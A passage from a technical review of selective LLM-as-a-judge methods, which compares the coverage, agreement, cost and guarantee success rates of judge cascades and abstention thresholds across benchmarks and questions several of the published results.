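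Auto-J also allows ties. Random guessing is right a third of the time with three labels and half the time with two. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 63.2% of Auto-J pairs when it answered everything, and Jung and colleagues think the extra label may be why this is low. At an 80% target, GPT-4 alone could cover at most 79% of pairs, even if its confidence ordered the pairs perfectly. The smaller calibration set requires a wider margin, which lowers coverage further. Auto-J's 42.6% coverage therefore reflects the labels and the sample size as well as the difficulty of the comparisons.

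### What a higher target costs

A user who raises the target gets fewer verdicts and pays more for them. Jung and colleagues emphasize that at an 85% target on Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 accounted for only 17.5% of the evaluations, but that is its share of accepted verdicts. The cascade also calls GPT-4 on every item it skips, because GPT-4 is the last judge. GPT-4's accepted verdicts made up 11% of all items and the skipped items another 37%, so the cascade called GPT-4 on 48% of the dataset.

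The next table shows the same calculation for each target on Chatbot Arena. The last column is the sum of the items GPT-4 accepted and the items the cascade skipped.

| Target | Average agreement | Coverage | GPT-4's share of accepted verdicts | Items sent to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.3% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 75.2% | 99.9% | 1.3% | 1% |
| 80% | 81.7% | 79.1% | 11.9% | 30% |
| 85% | 86.2% | 63.2% | 17.5% | 48% |
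| 90% | 90.8% | 48.1% | 26.3% | 65% |

The cascade sent about 0.4 items to GPT-4 for each verdict it accepted at an 80% target, and 1.3 at a 90% target. Most of the additional spending at high targets goes to items that never receive a verdict.

At low targets the cascade saves money by accepting more of the cheap judges' verdicts. With a 75% target, Mistral-7B gave 94% of the verdicts, and average agreement with humans was 75.2%. GPT-4 would have agreed with humans on about 78% of the same dataset while judging every item. Setting the target below the strongest judge's own agreement therefore makes the evaluation cheaper but less accurate. A low target doesn't suit someone who wants the best agreement available, because the cascade can't be relied on to exceed it.

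### Fewer simulated annotators, or cheaper judges

The researchers also varied the number of simulated annotators on Chatbot Arena, with an 85% target. Costs include only payments to OpenAI and are relative to the cost of calling GPT-4 once on every item.

| Simulated annotators | Coverage | Average agreement | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.9% | 85.2% | 90.3% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 61.5% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 1.29 |
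| 3 | 62.1% | 85.5% | 90.3% | 1.92 |
| 5 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 91.0% | 2.85 |

Going from one simulated annotator to five raised coverage by 2.3 points and more than quadrupled the cost. The paper's claim that the cascade is about 40% cheaper than GPT-4 is based on GPT-4 running the same number of simulated annotators. With five annotators, the cascade costs nearly three times as much as a single GPT-4 call per item. One simulated annotator is the better choice for most users, since the money saved could pay for human labels on some of the skipped items.

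In another experiment, the researchers removed GPT-4 from the cascade and put Mixtral-8×7B, a larger open model, between Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. The target was 80%, and each cascade used one simulated annotator.

| Judges | Coverage | Average agreement | Success rate | Cost relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no skipping | 100% | 77.8% | 13.9% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 77.6% | 80.2% | 90.5% | 21.5% |
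| Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8×7B, GPT-3.5 | 68.3% | 80.3% | 90.8% | 12.6% |

The cheaper cascade had the same agreement as the cascade with GPT-4, but its coverage was 9.3 percentage points lower. For every 100 items, including GPT-4 produced about nine more verdicts and added about the cost of nine GPT-4 calls, or one call per extra verdict. If humans label the items the cascade skips, including GPT-4 saves money whenever a human label costs more than one GPT-4 call, which is nearly always the case.

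Both cost figures are probably too low. The cheaper cascade's 12.6% leaves out the cost of running the two open models. If the other cascade worked as described, it called GPT-4 on every item it declined to judge, which was 22.4% of them. Unless those items were unusually short, these calls alone would cost more than the reported 21.5% of the baseline, before counting GPT-3.5 or any verdicts GPT-4 gave.

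Brahman's (2025) talk on this work, *Balancing Compliance and Reliability*, presents the cheaper cascade as agreeing with humans more than GPT-4 does, at 12% of the cost. This compares the cascade's agreement on the 68.3% of items it accepted with GPT-4's agreement on all of them. The cheaper cascade's real advantage is its price, because GPT-4 could skip items too. In the earlier comparison, GPT-4 with no margin reached roughly 85% agreement at 60.9% coverage, so it would probably exceed 80% at 68.3%.

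### Agreement suspiciously close to the target

In each of the main experiments, average agreement was only one or two points above the target. With so few calibration items, the exact bound should have produced a wider gap, so the small gap may not be a sign of efficiency.

On TL;DR, average coverage of 55.7% corresponds to about 279 accepted calibration items. Suppose, generously, that all 279 came from a single judge tested at the full δ of 0.10. With a 90% target, the exact bound allows at most 21 errors, so agreement on the calibration items must be at least 92.5%. The next table repeats this calculation for all three datasets and compares the result with agreement on the test items.

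| Dataset and target | Accepted calibration items | Errors allowed | Calibration agreement required | Average test agreement | Highest in 1,000 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | 279 | 21 | 92.5% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | 316 | 38 | 88.0% | 86.2% | 87.3% |
| Auto-J, 80% | 167 | 26 | 84.4% | 82.1% | 83.3% |

On every dataset, the highest test agreement in 1,000 splits was below the calibration agreement that a typical split needed. Test agreement can be somewhat lower than calibration agreement because the calibration labels helped to choose the threshold, but stopping at the first failure keeps that effect small. The actual requirement is also much stricter than the one in the table, because a cascade tests each judge separately at a third of δ. If TL;DR's 279 items are divided among the judges in the reported proportions, the exact bound allows two errors for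 Mistral-7B, two for GPT-3.5 and five for GPT-4. Calibration agreement would then have to be about 97%, six points above the average test agreement.

The success rates raise a similar doubt. Setting δ = 0.10 only puts an upper limit of 10% on the chance of a miss. In a cascade, one judge can miss the target while the others make up for it, so the success rate should usually be well above 90%. Every calibrated cascade in the tables above had a success rate between 90.2% and 91.0%, yet Jung and colleagues describe a rate just over 90% as what δ = 0.10 should produce.

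The experiment with cheaper judges contains another mismatch. GPT-4 without skipping averaged 77.8% agreement but reached 80% in 13.9% of splits, which implies that agreement varied by about two points from split to split. The cascade with GPT-4 averaged 80.2% and reached 80% in 90.5% of splits, which would require agreement to vary far less on the same dataset.

A rerun with newer judges did not reproduce the steady 90%. Jin and colleagues also used 500 calibration items, δ = 0.10 and 1,000 splits, with an 85% target and two cascades that ended in the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Using simulated annotators, the cascades met the target in 90.2% and 74.0% of splits on Chatbot Arena, and in 73.6% and 59.0% on TL;DR. Valid thresholds should not miss the target that often. The experiments may have applied a smaller margin than the method calls for, which would explain the results in both papers,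 but the papers don't give enough detail to confirm this.

The theorem rests on its proof and is unaffected, but someone who applies the published procedure with 500 labels will probably see agreement several points above the target and coverage below the figures reported here.

### What random splits can and cannot show

A random split draws calibration and test items from the same pool, which makes them exchangeable by construction. The theorem already covers this case, so a high success rate mainly confirms that the code implements the method correctly. A low rate is more informative because it points to a mistake. Random splits are also a fair way to estimate the average trade-off on one dataset and to show what goes wrong without a margin.

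Repeated splits can also show how much the results depend on the particular split. Jung and colleagues report the lowest and highest agreement over the 1,000 splits, but only the average coverage. A user who labels a single calibration set would want to know how far coverage can fall with an unlucky one.

The 1,000 splits all came from the same pool of about 5,200 Chatbot Arena items, so their results are not independent. If every item outside the calibration set was used for testing, any two test sets shared about 90% of their items. When Mistral-7B accepted everything at the 70% target, agreement ranged only from 72.7% to 74.1%, because the splits differed only in which 500 items were left out. Running more splits gives a more precise success rate for this pool, and 1,000 are enough to bring its standard error down to about one point, but it doesn't reduce the chance that the pool itself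 is unusual. At the 85% target, the cascade accepted about 3,300 items, and agreement on a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.2 points regardless of the number of splits.

The larger limitation is that the calibration and test sets share the same chatbots, the same kinds of visitors asking questions, and the same labelling rules. Jung and colleagues ran a separate test in which the calibration and test answers came from different chatbots, and they collected new annotations to study which items the cascade skips. Neither question can be answered with random splits. A developer who calibrates on old Chatbot Arena votes and then judges a new model's answers to legal questions is using the threshold under conditions that these experiments didn't test.

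## The same target on summaries, dialogue and preference benchmarks

Coverage can be compared across tasks only at the same target. Badshah and colleagues required 90% agreement on five sets of preference pairs, and Jin and colleagues required 85% on four datasets. Coverage ranged from 2% to more than 99%, depending on how often the judge was right, how well its confidence ranked the verdicts, and what the labels recorded. On some of Jin and colleagues' datasets, the accepted verdicts missed the target so often that the coverage figures mean little.

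### Coverage at 90% agreement

For each benchmark, Badshah and colleagues took 2,000 pairs on which humans had a clear preference. They calibrated SCOPE on half the pairs, tested it on the other half, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. They used bidirectional entropy as the confidence score. The table shows average coverage and, in brackets, the ceiling for a perfect ordering, which is the judge's overall agreement divided by 0.9. Skywork-Critic is a small model trained specifically to compare answers.

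| Judge | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% (82%) | 43% (85%) | 59% (90%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% (85%) | 47% (88%) | 89% (97%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50% (87%) | 55% (88%) | 98% (99%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% (85%) | 58% (90%) | 94% (98%) |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 38% (86%) | 40% (85%) | over 99% (100%) |

The high coverage on RewardBench comes mostly from accurate verdicts. Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the label on 89.4% of those pairs before skipping any, so it reached the target by dropping fewer than 2% of them. On MT-Bench the same judge agreed with the experts on 78.4% of pairs. If its confidence scores had ranked every correct verdict above every wrong one, it could have met the target at 87% coverage, but it reached only 50%. No confidence score could close that whole 37-point gap, because some expert votes are unpredictable.

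Which benchmark is harder depends on the judge. Four of the five judges covered more of Chatbot Arena than of MT-Bench. Qwen2.5-14B covered more of MT-Bench, even though it agreed with humans less often there (76.6%, against 79.0% on Chatbot Arena). Its confidence ranked verdicts better on MT-Bench, with an AUROC of 0.777 against 0.744.

Badshah and colleagues also tried the two smaller Qwen judges on JudgeBench and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preferences between harmful and safe responses.

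| Judge and benchmark | Overall agreement | AUROC | Ceiling | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.6% | 0.648 | 78% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 68.2% | 0.689 | 76% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, JudgeBench | 58.2% | 0.583 | 65% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, JudgeBench | 60.4% | 0.597 | 67% | 11% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the larger judge agreed with humans less often but still had higher coverage, so its advantage must come from how well it ranked its answers by confidence. On JudgeBench, both judges were only slightly better than chance, and their confidence ranked their answers little better than a random ordering would. The JudgeBench results reflect the limits of these two judges more than the difficulty of the task, since the best of the 21 newer judges that Norman and colleagues tested was right on 96% of the pairs and would not need to skip any to meet a 90% target.

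### Separating weak verdicts from weak confidence

The ceiling is a useful first check, but it understates how much overall agreement matters. Qwen2.5-7B's ceiling is only three points lower on MT-Bench than on Chatbot Arena, while its coverage is 18 points lower. Comparing only the ceilings would wrongly attribute nearly all of the drop in coverage to the confidence score.

The conclusion changes under a simple model in which the confidence scores of right and wrong verdicts follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the measured AUROC. For Qwen2.5-7B, this model predicts 16% coverage on MT-Bench and 33% on Chatbot Arena. Both predictions are about ten points too low, but the gap between them is about right. Starting from the MT-Bench figures, raising only the overall agreement to its Chatbot Arena level adds about 8 points of predicted coverage, and raising only the AUROC adds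 about 9, so agreement and AUROC contribute about equally to the gap.

A small change in agreement has this large effect because an imperfect score discards many correct verdicts for each error it removes. A judge with fewer errors to remove therefore keeps many more of its correct verdicts.

The same model gives an estimate of the coverage newer judges might achieve. For Qwen2.5-32B on MT-Bench, it predicts 46% coverage, close to the measured 50%. If overall agreement rose to 85%, the top of the range Norman and colleagues found on that benchmark, and the AUROC stayed the same, predicted coverage would be 77%. This projection is rough because a newer judge's confidence might rank its verdicts better or worse.

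### How coverage changes with the target

Badshah and colleagues also varied the target on MT-Bench. The ceilings are again in brackets.

| Target | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% (78%) | 7% (81%) |
| 90% | 25% (82%) | 54% (85%) |
| 85% | 56% (87%) | 79% (90%) |
| 80% | 80% (92%) | 95% (96%) |
| 75% | 99% (98%) | 100% (100%) |

Llama-3.1-70B was within a point of its ceiling at an 80% target, but at 95% it covered less than a tenth of what a perfect ordering would allow. The strictest targets depend on the judge's most confident verdicts, and some of those are wrong. Qwen2.5-7B's coverage at 95% was only 1.8%. SCOPE needs at least 20 accepted calibration items at this target, and 1.8% of 1,000 is 18, so in some splits the judge almost certainly skipped everything, leaving a user with no verdicts.

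Adding a different judge may not remove these confident errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies JEV, a commercial judge that returns only a decision and its probability. The paper cites a comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three low-priced language models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. A cascade that began with JEV saved money but was barely more accurate than the best single judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a cascade's largest gain over the best single judge was 3.7 points, on a dataset where that judge was weak. On seven datasets, a cascade matched the best language-model judge for less than half its cost. These results concern accuracy and cost, not coverage, but they suggest that cascades of current judges will help users save money more than they will help them reach a 95% target.

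One coverage in the 75% row is above the ceiling, which is possible only if the judge missed the target. Qwen2.5-7B agreed with humans on 73.8% of the pairs, so if it accepted 99.1% of them, at most 74.5% (73.8 / 99.1) of the accepted verdicts can have been right. The average risk was therefore at least 25.5%, although Badshah and colleagues report that it stayed below the 25% limit for every judge and dataset. The miss is small and fits the flaw in SCOPE's proof. When the calibration half has fewer errors than usual, SCOPE accepts nearly everything, and the test half then has more.

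### What the average risk leaves out

At a 90% target, SCOPE's average risk was so close to the 10% limit that many individual splits must have exceeded it. For Skywork-Critic on MT-Bench, risk averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across splits. If the distribution was roughly bell-shaped, the guarantee success rate, meaning the share of splits that met the target, would be about 54%. On PKU-SafeRLHF it would be between 55% and 58%. SCOPE guarantees only the average risk, so a user who calibrates once should consider these rates alongside the coverage table.

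Requiring success in most splits would reduce coverage. On MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B accepted about 543 of 1,000 calibration items. With that many accepted items and δ = 0.10, the exact bound allows an observed risk of about 8%, so the judge's coverage would be between the 54% it had at a 90% target and the 7% it had at 95%.

Very low average risks can also be misleading. With only 50 calibration labels, Qwen2.5-7B covered 19% of MT-Bench at an average risk of 5.7%, which is better than the target. But with 1,000 labels and a 95% target, it could cover only 2%. The average is probably low because the judge accepted nothing in many splits, which counted as zero risk. If so, its risk in the remaining splits was well above 5.7%. The same probably applies to its 5.2% average risk on JudgeBench, where the standard deviation was 8.6 points.

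More labels usually raised coverage, but not by much beyond the first few hundred. For all four main judges on all three main benchmarks, coverage with 200 labels was at most six points below coverage with 1,000. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, coverage was slightly higher with 200 labels.

### Comparisons that change more than the rule

The SCOPE paper reports that its method accepts up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods at the same risk. That figure comes from Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, where SCOPE's coverage was 24.6% and a threshold with no statistical margin reached 10.2%. With the same confidence score, leaving out the margin could only increase coverage. The simpler method covered less because it used the plain probability from one reading of each pair, so the comparison mainly shows the value of reading each pair in both orders.

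A comparison with the method of Jung and colleagues has the same problem. On MT-Bench at a 90% target, Badshah and colleagues report these coverages:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bound with votes of simulated annotators | 23% | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| SCOPE with bidirectional entropy | 25% | 50% | 50% | 54% |

Badshah and colleagues again used the annotators' votes instead of averaged probabilities, so in practice the test accepted only unanimous verdicts. A stronger judge therefore couldn't get more coverage from a finer threshold. The exact bound is stricter than SCOPE's rule, but with 1,000 calibration items this alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

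### Labels and the choice of pairs

Labels differ between benchmarks, and a few unusual ones in the calibration set can sharply reduce coverage. Badshah and colleagues flipped a random share of the calibration labels and left the test labels unchanged. Qwen2.5-32B's coverage on Chatbot Arena fell from 55% to 28% with 5% of the calibration labels flipped, and to 7% with 10% flipped.

The arithmetic explains why. If a share ε of labels is flipped at random and the judge's true risk is r, its measured risk is

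r(1 − ε) + (1 − r)ε = ε + r(1 − 2ε)

When 5% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.05), a judge with a measured risk of 10% has a true risk of about 5.6%. The judge must therefore be right more than 94% of the time to appear to meet a 90% target. In the experiment, the true risk was between 4.6% and 5.6% in all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark. With 10% of labels flipped, even a judge that was never wrong would have a measured risk of 10%.

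Badshah and colleagues regard this as a safe failure, because bad labels make the judge decline more often. That holds when the labeling mistakes are random, but if annotators share a judge's bias, for instance toward longer answers, the labels will mark some of its errors as correct and make the threshold too lenient.

Removing ties makes a benchmark easier, because humans found those pairs hard to separate and a judge would probably have skipped many of them. Someone judging new answers can't remove ties in advance, so coverage may be lower than in the tables, and some verdicts that pass the threshold may be on pairs that humans would have called equal.

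Coverage also depends on which models wrote the answers. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, had four open models continue 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support (ESConv), social chat over several sessions (MSC) and everyday dialogues from a comprehension test (DREAM). Three annotators from the research team compared the replies in 600 pairs per collection. The four models differed clearly in quality on ESConv, so the judge often compared a good reply with a plainly worse one, which makes a confident verdict easier. The models were closer in quality on MSC.

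Their limit of α = 0.10 applies to the generalised risk defined earlier, which is wrong accepted verdicts as a share of *all* pairs, so it doesn't mean 90% agreement. Dividing that risk by coverage gives the error rate among accepted verdicts. The next table shows this rate for a single judge that used the probability of its chosen label. The last column shows how many pairs it could have accepted at random with the same share of errors.

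| Collection | Agreement without skipping | Coverage | Wrong accepted verdicts, share of all pairs | Agreement among accepted verdicts | Coverage with random skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | 87.3% | 81.5% | 9.4% | 88.5% | 74% |
| DREAM | 72.0% | 46.3% | 9.3% | 79.9% | 33% |
| MSC | 65.4% | 34.6% | 10.3% | 70.2% | 30% |

On MSC the judge skipped nearly two-thirds of the pairs, but its agreement rose by only five points. Almost all of the reduction in errors came from giving fewer verdicts. A user who wanted 90% agreement would get much less coverage than the table shows, perhaps none on MSC.

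Asking the same judge three times with different prompts and taking a majority vote helped more. On MSC, coverage rose to 49.5% and agreement among accepted verdicts rose to about 80%. These figures are approximate because Cheng and colleagues averaged over only five splits, each with about 50 conversations for calibration. Still, the gain is large enough to suggest that judging a close pair of replies only once is a poor basis for either the verdict or the confidence.

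### Two cascades at 85% agreement

Jin and colleagues ran two cascades on four datasets at an 85% target. One went from Llama3-8B to Qwen2.5-72B, the other from Mistral-7B to Llama3-70B, and both ended with GPT-OSS-120B. Each cell gives coverage, then the guarantee success rate.

| Dataset | Cascade begins with | Label probability | Simulated annotators | Learned ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Llama3-8B | 37.6%, 86.9% | 34.1%, 90.8% | 38.4%, 94.8% |
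| AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B | 54.5%, 64.7% | 52.6%, 72.8% | 54.5%, 82.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama3-8B | 58.6%, 0% | 31.0%, 46.9% | 36.9%, 51.6% |
| HH-RLHF | Mistral-7B | 72.3%, 0% | 42.5%, 37.0% | 47.2%, 42.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Llama3-8B | 56.2%, 87.1% | 51.8%, 90.2% | 56.4%, 92.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Mistral-7B | 83.6%, 72.3% | 84.8%, 74.0% | 85.2%, 77.9% |
| TL;DR | Llama3-8B | 43.8%, 74.9% | 45.8%, 73.6% | 47.6%, 79.2% |
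| TL;DR | Mistral-7B | 55.4%, 59.6% | 58.9%, 59.0% | 58.9%, 64.3% |

Only a few of these coverage figures are comparable. With simulated annotators, the Llama3-8B cascade met the target in about 90% of splits on both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, covering 34% of AlpacaEval and 52% of Chatbot Arena. This suggests that Chatbot Arena was easier for this cascade. On TL;DR, it covered 46% but met the target in only 74% of splits, so a threshold that met the target reliably would have covered less.

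The Mistral-7B cascade had higher coverage than the Llama3-8B cascade in every comparison, but it met the target less often, except with label probability on HH-RLHF, where neither cascade ever met it. Its 85% coverage on Chatbot Arena isn't an improvement over the 63% that Jung and colleagues reported for their older cascade at the same target, because the Mistral-7B cascade missed that target in about a quarter of the splits.

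HH-RLHF had the lowest success rates with every score. Its pairs can be hard to judge on any criterion. In one example from Jin and colleagues, a user asks how to rob a casino. One reply advises against it and adds that the assistant will have to fight the user, and the other suggests writing a Python script. Jin and colleagues don't report how often the judges agreed with humans overall, so readers can't calculate ceilings or tell whether wrong verdicts or poor ordering did more to lower HH-RLHF's success rates.

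### Does non-monotone confidence explain the misses?

With δ = 0.10, the target should hold for at least 90% of calibration sets. Jin and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to confidence scores that are not monotone, but the proof doesn't require monotone risk, and their own results don't support this explanation well.

Simulated annotators' confidence was not monotone for Llama3-8B on Chatbot Arena, yet the cascade that began with this judge met the target there in 90.2% of splits. The success rate was lower on HH-RLHF (46.9%) than on AlpacaEval (90.8%), even though simulated annotators ranked verdicts better on HH-RLHF for both Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B.

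The learned ranker had the highest success rate in all eight rows, beating simulated annotators by 2.5 to 9.3 points, so better ordering seems to help. But its success rate stayed below 90% in six rows, and something other than ordering must account for most of the shortfall.

An appendix to the paper adds a simulation as further support. Each simulated item has a true probability of agreement, and its confidence is that probability plus random noise. More noise makes the ranking worse and makes the agreement curve fall more often as the threshold rises. But the simulation doesn't choose a threshold or check whether one meets a target, so it isn't direct evidence about success rates. If the noise is normally distributed, the true agreement curve here never falls as the threshold rises, however strong the noise is. The falls that Jin and colleagues counted would then come from measuring an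 increasingly flat curve on a limited sample.

### Small test sets, empty splits and errors in the procedure

Small test sets can cause misses even when the threshold is valid. In the worst case, every valid threshold has a true agreement of exactly 85% and misses the target on about half of the test sets, so the success rate is about half of 90%, or 45%. Three of the HH-RLHF success rates with simulated annotators or the learned ranker are near or below this limit (46.9%, 42.8% and 37.0%).

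The worst case is also unrealistic, because the exact bound should leave a margin. At 31.0% coverage, about 155 of the 500 calibration items are accepted. Even if one judge accepted all of them and used the full δ, the bound would allow only 17 errors, so agreement on the calibration items would be at least 89%. If the test set also had only 155 accepted items, agreement there would fall below 85% in about one split in eight, but in the experiment it fell below 85% in more than half of the splits.

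Another possibility is that the cascade skipped every item in some splits. Agreement is then undefined, and a program might record a failure even though the guarantee holds. The published averages can't rule this out for simulated annotators. If about half of the splits on HH-RLHF had every item skipped, average coverage could still be 31%.

Empty splits can't explain the results for label probability on HH-RLHF. Coverage in a single split can't exceed 100%, so average coverage of 58.6% means the Llama3-8B cascade accepted something in at least 586 of the 1,000 splits, and it missed the target in all of them. By the same reasoning, the Mistral-7B cascade missed it in at least 723. Invalid thresholds should account for at most 100 misses, and small test sets for about half of the other 900, or about 550 misses in total in the worst case. Both cascades exceeded that number, so either the experiment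 didn't apply the test as described or the calibration and test items came from different sources.

Several mistakes could have this kind of effect. If each judge in a cascade of three used the full δ instead of a third of it, the chance that at least one threshold was invalid could reach 30%. That might explain success rates near 70%, but not 0%. Continuing to look for a passing threshold after the first failure would also cause more misses. Leaving out the margin would produce success rates near 50%, as it did for GPT-4 in Jung and colleagues' experiments.

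The appendix to Jin and colleagues' paper reports further tests of the ranker and prints sample items, but it doesn't say how large the test sets were, how the cascade divided δ, or how empty splits were handled. If the paper gave the number of accepted calibration items and errors for each judge in each split, readers could recompute the bound and answer most of these questions.

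## Verdicts other than a choice between two answers

Besides choosing between two answers, a judge may check a single answer for factual errors, pick the best of ten, or rate a summary from 1 to 5. On some of these tasks, an unsure judge can do something other than skip, such as look up a fact or give a range of ratings.

### Checking facts, with a web search before skipping

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* tests judges on factual questions. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, answered 2,000 questions from each of four collections: TriviaQA, NQ-Open, PopQA and HotpotQA. The HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. Four small judges then marked each of the models' answers true or false without seeing the correct answer.

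The judge relies on memory and searches the web only if it is unsure. The system then adds the top three search results to the prompt, and the judge skips the item if it is still unsure.

One question asked which North African country's flag is plain green, and the model answered Chad. From memory, the judge Qwen3-14B approved this and described Chad's flag as a solid green rectangle. The search results named Libya, and the judge changed its verdict to false. (The reference answer, Libya, is itself out of date, because Libya replaced that flag in 2011.)

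The researchers divided each collection into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table shows coverage at a maximum tolerated risk of 20%, first from memory alone and then with search.

| Judge | Answers written by | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | 47% → 91% | 1% → 14% | 4% → 100% | 0% → 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 59% → 100% | 7% → 82% | 3% → 100% | 5% → 74% |
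| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | 87% → 100% | 14% → 81% | 15% → 100% | 35% → 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 77% → 100% | 22% → 83% | 21% → 100% | 40% → 85% |
| Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-70B | 67% → 98% | 7% → 32% | 5% → 35% | 9% → 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | 82% → 99% | 22% → 47% | 8% → 48% | 27% → 47% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-70B | 84% → 100% | 12% → 51% | 15% → 77% | 24% → 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | 48% → 86% | 2% → 32% | 12% → 77% | 2% → 27% |

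The second verdicts were much more accurate. When Qwen3-8B judged its own NQ-Open answers, it was right 54% of the time from memory and 79% with search, so it had to remove few errors to reach an 80% target. With search, all four judges were right about at least 84% of Qwen3-8B's PopQA answers and could accept every verdict. The figures with search may be somewhat too high because, as discussed earlier, they come from trying different threshold pairs without correcting for it.

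Only part of the gain comes from the search results. The researchers also ran the second prompt with no results in it. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B covered 5% of its own answers from memory, 57% with the empty search prompt and 74% with real results, so the new wording alone produced about three-quarters of the gain. Asking the judge to check its first verdict raised coverage only to 7%. The paper's text states that no version without search exceeded 7%, but its own table lists 57% for the empty search prompt.

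The search prompt calls for a verdict of "true" if the search results support the answer. With no results, the judge probably says "false" more often, which is usually right when a weak model has answered hard questions. The published tables don't give the share of answers that were correct, so readers can't tell how accurate a judge would be if it rejected every answer.

### Stronger models and automatic labels

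With search, coverage was usually lower when the judges evaluated the stronger model. Qwen3-8B's coverage on NQ-Open fell from 82% for its own answers to 47% for Llama-3.1-70B's, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 71%. A stronger model's mistakes are probably more plausible and harder to expose with three search snippets. Qwen3-4B covered more of the stronger model's answers on three of the four collections, although the paper describes the drop as general.

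From memory, Qwen3-8B did better on the stronger model's answers, with coverage rising from 7% to 22% on NQ-Open. A judge that approves most answers will be right more often when more of them are correct. A threshold calibrated on one model's answers may therefore be wrong for another's, even on the same questions.

"Agreement" in these experiments means agreement with a label from another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with the reference answers and decided whether the meaning matched. This made it easy to label 1,000 calibration items, but coverage depends heavily on the matching rule. At a 15% risk limit, Qwen3-14B covered 56% of Qwen3-8B's NQ-Open answers under this rule and none when the label required an exact text match or enough shared words. Text matching marks a correct answer as wrong if it uses different words, so a judge that rightly approves the answer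 appears to have made an error.

The method also searches more often than necessary. Qwen3-14B could cover 87% of TriviaQA from memory alone, but when search was available, it settled only 45% of the items from memory. The calibration procedure maximises coverage without trying to limit searches. A better confidence score could reduce searches and raise coverage. On HotpotQA with a 10% limit, Qwen3-8B covered 4% with its own probabilities and 44% after the researchers fine-tuned a small add-on to predict whether its verdicts were right.

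### Picking the best of many candidates

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* tests judges on picking the best of 5, 10 or 20 answers, which is harder than choosing between two. With ten candidates, GPT-OSS-120B picked the human-preferred answer on only 54% to 60% of items. At an 81% target, its coverage could therefore be at most 67% to 74%, even if its confidence scores ranked every correct pick above every wrong one.

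Confidence also becomes a poorer guide as candidates are added. The paper measures this by calculating agreement at 20 evenly spaced confidence thresholds. Its *ranking loss* is the share of threshold pairs in which the stricter threshold has lower agreement. A loss of 0 means that agreement never falls as the threshold rises, and a random order would give 0.5. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, the loss was 0.14 with 5 candidates, 0.24 with 10 and 0.34 with 20.

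The paper's explanation is that the judge has to spread its probability over more answers. Shrinking every item's top probability in the same proportion wouldn't change the order of the items, so the harm must come from uneven spreading. A top probability of 0.40 is fairly reassuring if nine rivals share the rest equally, but not if one rival has 0.38. Close rivals are more common among 20 candidates than among five.

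The proposed remedy first makes a shortlist and then decides whether to pick from it:

1. On the calibration items, rank the candidates by the judge's average probability over five simulated annotators, and find the shortest list length k that includes the human-preferred answer about 90% of the time.
2. For each new item, keep only the top k candidates.
3. Score the candidates again within the shortlist, and use the gap between the best and second-best scores as the confidence.
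4. Accept the best candidate if this gap reaches a threshold chosen with the exact binomial bound, and otherwise skip the item.

If the shortlist contains the preferred answer 90% of the time and the final choice is right 90% of the time when it does, overall agreement is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Multiplying the rates assumes that the shortlist misses the preferred answer no more often among accepted items than it does overall. The guarantee for pairs doesn't need this assumption. It held in the paper's tests. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR with ten candidates, the shortlist missed the preferred answer on 8.4% of all items but on only 0.5% of those with a gap of at least 0.8.

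The next table gives coverage and then the guarantee success rate over 1,000 splits, with ten candidates, an 81% target and δ = 0.10. The one-stage method applies the same kind of confidence score to all ten candidates.

| Judge and method | TL;DR | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, one stage | 35%, 63.1% | 30%, 57.8% | 39%, 68.3% | 33%, 61.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, two stages | 45%, 95.1% | 40%, 93.7% | 49%, 96.4% | 43%, 94.3% |
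| Qwen2.5-72B, one stage | 50%, 72.6% | 44%, 67.4% | 52%, 75.3% | 49%, 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, two stages | 64%, 95.8% | 58%, 94.6% | 66%, 96.2% | 63%, 95.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one stage | 56%, 76.4% | 50%, 71.7% | 58%, 79.3% | 55%, 74.8% |
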